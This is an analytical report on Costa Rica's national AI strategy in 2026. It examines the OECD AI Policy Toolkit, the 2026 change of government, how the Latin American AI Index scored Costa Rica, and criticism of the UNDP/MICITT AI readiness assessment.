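The OECD released the toolkit on 2 June 2026. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* described it as a first version that does not prescribe policies, and the OECD's documentation calls it a pilot. The toolkit adapts its questions to the country. For example, a government without suitable chips for training and running AI models does not get a question about its policy on access to high-performance computing. The toolkit searches for policy examples by meaning as well as exact words, and shows AI-generated answers beside the source documents so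 that users can check them.

The released version is more modest than the one Bogantes had described. The OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* states that the toolkit does not grade policies, recommend mandatory approaches or give official endorsements. This probably makes governments more willing to use it, but it also means that Costa Rica will not get an independent judgement from it of how well the country follows the Principles. The quality of examples drawn from OECD.AI will also depend on the entries there, and the entry for the ENIA still lists its action plan as "under construction".

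Bogantes introduced the toolkit in a post on the OECD website on 3 June. She wrote that, in her experience, "the hardest part is rarely agreeing on principles"; it is finding concrete examples of how others made them work. In November 2026, the OECD.AI page for *From dialogue to delivery* listed the toolkit in the site's menu of tools.

### The change of government in 2026

Laura Fernández succeeded Rodrigo Chaves as president on 8 May 2026. She kept many figures from the previous government and made Chaves minister of the presidency and of finance, according to Q Costa Rica's *President Rodrigo Chaves will continue in the new government of Costa Rica*.

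Bogantes was still minister on 30 April, when Ávalos addressed his report to her. She wrote about AI policy after the handover, in the OECD post and in *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*, a September article in La Nación on the UN's work on AI governance, but neither piece shows that she remained minister. Ávalos, who had led the ENIA's implementation and much of the work on the toolkit, left MICITT when his appointment ended on 7 May. He named no successor in his report.

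The new government has continued to promote AI in public services. On 19 August MICITT signed a 12-month agreement with Google Cloud to explore projects in areas such as health, education and transport. The agreement does not commit Google to supplying any services, according to La Nación's *Micitt detalla alcances y plazo del acuerdo firmado*. MICITT is also developing an assistant, due in the first half of 2027, to guide people through government procedures. Umaña Rojas's (2026) article on the project, *Micitt desarrolla un asistente con IA que le guiaría en trámites públicos*, does not mention the ENIA.

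The strategy nevertheless appears to stand. It runs until 2027, and the AILA assessment treated it as current in September 2026. *Evaluación de IA* (Murillo, 2026) reported that the assessment advised Costa Rica to carry out its existing plans instead of writing a new vision. This is only a recommendation, and the new government could still revise the ENIA. Ávalos wrote in April that a redesign of national science, technology and innovation policies was due to begin during 2026.

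## Costa Rica in the Latin American AI Index, 2023–2026

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) grades and ranks countries, whereas the OECD toolkit does not grade them and UNESCO does not rank them on its readiness assessment. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) have produced four editions of the index since 2023. Costa Rica rose from ninth place in 2024 to fifth in 2025, mostly because MICITT had published the ENIA, and it was still fifth in October 2026.

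### How CENIA and ECLAC calculate the score

Each country gets a score from 0 to 100 in three dimensions. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, these had the following weights:

- Enabling factors, 40 per cent: digital infrastructure, data and human talent.
- Research, development and adoption, 35 per cent: scientific research, innovation, and the use of AI by industry, government and the public.
- Governance, 25 per cent: vision and institutions, international links, and regulation.

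CENIA and ECLAC calculate the three scores from more than a hundred sub-indicators. They rescale some of the raw data relative to the lowest and highest values in the region, so a country's score can change because another country has improved. They also fill some data gaps with statistical estimates.

*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025), the main report on the third edition, classifies countries with more than 60 points as "pioneers", those with 35 to 60 as "adopters" and those below 35 as "explorers". Costa Rica has been an adopter since at least 2024.

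### Where international commitments earn points

A companion volume with the same title, by Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), contains the country files and the method. Its weights show how much each governance indicator could add to a country's total in 2025 and how much it added to Costa Rica's.

| Governance indicator | What earns points | Maximum | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | 18 features of a national strategy | 6.25 | 5.44 |
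| Involvement of society | Consultation when writing the strategy | 3.13 | 2.34 |
| Institution | A body in charge of AI policy | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Work on standards | Taking part in two ISO committees | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| International bodies | Joining multilateral AI initiatives | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| AI regulation | AI laws or bills | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Data protection | A law and an authority | 1.50 | 0.75 |
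| Cybersecurity | Results in a global cybersecurity index | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Ethics and sustainability | Includes green data centres and renewable energy | 3.75 | 2.47 |

Costa Rica's acceptance of the OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation would count under the indicator for international bodies. Soto and colleagues say the initiatives it covers include declarations and ethical principles, but they leave out regional agreements because most countries sign them. Costa Rica received full marks, as did 15 of the other 18 countries, so this indicator has little effect on the ranking. Costa Rica also received full marks in 2024, when it ranked ninth.

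The indicator for work on standards covers only ISO, the international body for technical standards, so Costa Rica's work on the OECD toolkit could not add to its score on that indicator.

The Latin American AI Index scores a national strategy on 18 features, each worth up to about 0.35 points of the total. Costa Rica received full marks on 15 of them, two thirds of the marks on another because a ministry (MICITT) rather than the presidency wrote the strategy (ENIA), and zero for its budget and for updating the document. Seven of the features, including gender, sustainability and the budget, were new in 2025, so MICITT could not have written the ENIA to score well on them.

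Ten of the features concern the strategy's subject matter, such as ethics, data, research and gender, and Costa Rica received full marks on all ten. Many of these subjects also appear in the OECD or UNESCO text, but most AI strategies would cover data and research anyway. Cuba missed only ethics and gender. Argentina, which had also signed the OECD Principles, missed gender and sustainability. Its policy dates from 2019, two years before UNESCO's members adopted its text.

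The marks for subject matter are also all or nothing. The ENIA's material on gender, where UNESCO's influence is clearest, earned 0.35 points, and a much shorter passage could have earned the same. A country would also gain 0.35 points for specifying the amount of its AI budget.

Some other scoring rules have odd effects. A strategy from 2024 or 2025 gets full marks for its age, while one from 2022 or 2023 gets two thirds. If MICITT had published the ENIA in August 2023 as planned, Costa Rica would have scored about 0.1 points less in 2025. Costa Rica also lost marks on data protection because the rules do not treat a law as fully in force while the legislature is considering a bill to modernise it. An AI bill gets marks whatever it contains.

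### Costa Rica's scores and how far they are comparable

| Edition | Total | Rank | Enabling factors | Research, development and adoption | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33.41 | 8th | 38.37 | 36.88 | 41.67 |
| 2024, as published | 43.63 | 9th | 45.62 | 47.74 | 34.70 |
| 2024, corrected | 41.08 | 9th | 45.62 | 40.45 | 34.70 |
| 2025 | 53.83 | 5th | 49.92 | 41.34 | 77.55 |
| 2026 | 56.0 | 5th | 50.5 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

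The 2023 figures, in ILIA's *Costa Rica* (2024), are the least reliable. The total is lower than each of the three dimension scores, which is impossible for a weighted average of them. The 2023 governance score is a simple average of its three parts, whereas from 2024 vision and institutions made up half of the score. With the 2024 weights, Costa Rica's 2023 governance score would have been 30, so the apparent fall to 34.70 was a small rise.

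The ranks for those two years are not directly comparable either, because the 2024 edition covered more countries, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026).

CENIA and ECLAC later found errors in the 2024 edition, which they attributed to manual work in spreadsheets. They had left conference papers out of the research score, included research in the innovation score, and divided the number of billion-dollar start-ups in some countries by another country's population. The corrections lowered Costa Rica's total from 43.63 to 41.08 but did not change its rank. The corrected total is the right one to compare with later editions, although the original country file still shows the old one.

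In 2025 CENIA and ECLAC added 28 sub-indicators to the index and warned that the results were not fully comparable with those of 2024. In Costa Rica's 2025 file, the summary table has several governance scores in the wrong rows, and the passage on research and development is about Argentina. The detailed table is more reliable because its figures add up to the published total. ECLAC's English summary names Ecuador before Costa Rica in a list of adopters, but the list does not follow the ranking, in which Ecuador came tenth.

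The 2026 edition added Trinidad and Tobago, bringing the number of countries to 20. It also added a measure of whether people can afford paid generative AI tools. It measured computing power and professional skills more broadly, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

### Why Costa Rica rose four places in 2025

In the 2024 country file, ILIA attributed Costa Rica's low governance score to the lack of a national strategy and of an institution to oversee one. Costa Rica scored zero on both, and 25 for involving society in preparing a strategy. Its overall score for vision and institutions was therefore 6.25 out of 100, and it rose to 87.27 a year later.

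That change accounted for 10.1 of the 12.75 points Costa Rica gained over its corrected 2024 score. Without it, the country would have scored about 43.7 in 2025 and come ninth again, so the ENIA explains the whole improvement in rank, at least arithmetically.

Changes in method had smaller effects. Costa Rica's score for work on standards rose from zero to 50, adding 1.25 points to its total. Soto and colleagues explain that scores on this indicator changed because they began counting a second ISO committee, on information security. They also began measuring how much people use AI websites and generative AI apps, which helped Costa Rica's score. With the old weights for adoption, its total would have been about 1.4 points lower. Its score for AI regulation fell from 100 to 50 after they replaced a measure of risk mitigation with one of legislative progress.

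The strategy indicator already existed in 2024, so Costa Rica's gain did not come only from new questions. But some of what earned it marks is hard to verify. Costa Rica received full marks for having a clear mechanism to evaluate the ENIA, although the government has published no evaluation results. It also received full marks for its institutions because CENIA and ECLAC judged that more than one body was in charge of AI policy. In the OECD.AI database, however, the government had named only MICITT as responsible for the strategy. If CENIA and ECLAC had counted only one ministry, Costa Rica would have received half marks for its institutions, and its total would have been about 1.6 points lower.

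Soto and colleagues reported as one of their main findings for 2025 that AI governance in the region had "much plan and little action". Nine countries had a strategy, but only a few had given it a budget, an action plan or impact indicators. Costa Rica had an action plan and a way to monitor it, so the criticism applies mainly to its lack of a budget.

### The 2026 result

Costa Rica scored 56.0 points in 2026 and was the highest-placed country in Central America, as Murillo (2026), in *Costa Rica mantiene quinto lugar en índice regional de IA*, reported. He attributed the governance score of 80.5 largely to the ENIA. The weights from the previous editions give almost exactly the published total:

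| Dimension | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 50.5 | 40% | 20.2 |
| Research, development and adoption | 45.0 | 35% | 15.8 |
| Governance | 80.5 | 25% | 20.1 |
| Total | | | 56.1 |

Rounding can explain the difference of 0.1, so CENIA and ECLAC probably kept the same weights. Equal weights would have given 58.7.

Governance thus contributed about 20 of Costa Rica's 56 points, or 36 per cent of its score, although it has only a quarter of the weight. Costa Rica would have averaged 47.9 on the other two dimensions alone. It would struggle to climb much further through governance alone, because it would need a governance score of about 96 to pass 60 points and become a pioneer.

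Costa Rica ranked fifth, 0.8 points behind Colombia (56.8) and only 0.4 ahead of Argentina (55.6). The three pioneers, Chile, Brazil and Uruguay, scored at least 11 points more than Costa Rica.

Costa Rica still had no budget for its AI strategy. *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (El Español, 2026) reported that, according to the index, only Brazil and Colombia had money to carry out theirs. A country can therefore score 80.5 on governance without dedicated funding, so the score is limited as evidence of implementation.

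### Strong use of AI, weak research

Costa Rica's smaller rise in 2026 came more from research, development and adoption, which added 1.3 points to the total, than from governance, which added about 0.7. The 2025 edition, which has more detailed figures, shows a large gap within the research, development and adoption dimension between using AI and developing it.

Costa Ricans made 4.7 visits to AI websites per internet user, second only to Peru and above the regional average of 3.1. About 27 per cent of mobile subscribers actively used generative AI apps. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion* report put generative AI use in Costa Rica at 29.7 per cent, the highest in Latin America, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica lidera en uso de inteligencia artificial generativa en América Latina*. Costa Rica also led Central America in the affordability of paid AI tools in the 2026 index, according to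 Murillo (2026) in *Costa Rica lidera acceso a versiones pagadas por modelos de IA*.

Costa Rica was much weaker in research and development, ranking 11th in research and 12th in innovation and development. It spent 0.34 per cent of its GDP on research and development, about the regional average. The OECD's first recommendation to governments is to invest in AI research, so Costa Rica did poorly in an area where following the OECD's recommendations would cost money.

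The enabling factors were similarly uneven. Costa Rica had the third-highest score for human talent and the most certified data centres per inhabitant, but 5G networks covered only 9.8 per cent of the population. It came 13th for data, partly because the government published too little open data. The OECD Recommendation covers both data and connectivity, but the ENIA had done little yet to improve either.

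### MICITT's part in the index

Marlon Ávalos of MICITT sat on the technical advisory committee for the 2026 edition, which came out five months after he left the ministry. The other Costa Rican member Murillo named was Álvaro Solano, an engineering dean at the Universidad Latina.

For the 2025 edition, the committee had 70 members from 18 countries. They helped CENIA and ECLAC find data, answered questions about their countries and had ten days to comment on a draft. For the indicators on national strategies, ECLAC also surveyed governments and checked its findings with national contacts.

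CENIA and ECLAC relied partly on governments for evidence about those governments' own policies. Officials often know where the documents are, but they may also give generous answers. That risk is greatest for questions that require judgement, such as whether a mechanism for evaluating a strategy is clear. This does not mean that Ávalos influenced Costa Rica's marks.

### The AILA and its critics

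The AILA assessment of September 2026, by UNDP and MICITT, examined more closely whether Costa Rica could carry out its plans. It placed the country at a "systematic" stage of preparation, meaning the country had organised initiatives and an institutional base but not yet the operational capacity to use AI widely and safely.

Participants in the assessment's workshops described incompatible and poor-quality data, a lack of hardware in public institutions, excessive bureaucracy and weak coordination between agencies. The assessment also found gaps in data protection, cybersecurity and supervision of AI, as well as poor connectivity outside the Greater Metropolitan Area around San José. It concluded that the most visible gap was in implementation rather than vision. MICITT helped produce the assessment and had little reason to exaggerate these problems, so they are the more credible half of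 the findings.

Costa Rica's favourable results depend partly on which countries it is compared with. It does well beside its Latin American neighbours, but the AILA also noted that it remained below the OECD average in the OECD's Digital Government Index, despite recent improvements.

According to Murillo, the assessment's findings were consistent with ILIA, which showed Costa Rica lagging in data, research and "applied governance". This is correct for data and research. But governance was Costa Rica's best dimension in ILIA, and the index contains few measures of how well a government applies its policies. The two assessments differ more on governance than the AILA indicates.

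Murillo (2026) reported in *Expertos cuestionan resultados de evaluación de Inteligencia Artificial* that two Costa Rican specialists criticised the assessment within days. Tomás de Camino, who directs the School of Intelligent Systems at Universidad Cenfotec, objected mainly to the method. The two surveys received 81 responses in total, 45 from interested parties and 36 from experts, and 52 respondents (64.2 per cent) had links to government. He considered the result a study of perceptions, too small and not rigorous enough to present as an assessment of the whole field. He also thought it gave much more weight to governance than to companies, research, investment and computing infrastructure.

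The AILA drew on workshops and documents as well as surveys, but de Camino's figures are still a good reason not to treat it as a representative picture of AI in Costa Rica.

Jaime Figueres, president of the Fundación Costarricense de IA Responsable, a foundation for responsible AI, disputed the conclusion. "Having a strategy document does not mean having an adequate strategy," he argued, because a strategy with objectives, working groups and indicators could still rest on mistaken assumptions or fall behind the technology. He considered it a mistake to treat the existence of institutions as evidence of maturity. If the country had serious problems with data, talent, computing power and public capacity, he said, the ENIA might need a thorough revision rather than better execution. He also questioned whether UNDP was the right organisation to assess AI, and saw a problem of circular self-validation.

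Murillo's article included no reply from MICITT or UNDP.

Figueres was criticising the AILA, but his point about documents applies at least as much to ILIA, where the ENIA lifted Costa Rica four places within a year of its publication. His complaint about circularity also has some basis. MICITT wrote the strategy and helped produce the AILA, which counted the strategy as a strength and cited ILIA in support. Costa Rica's governance score in ILIA rested largely on the same strategy, and a MICITT official later advised on the index. The two assessments are therefore not independent evidence that the strategy is good.
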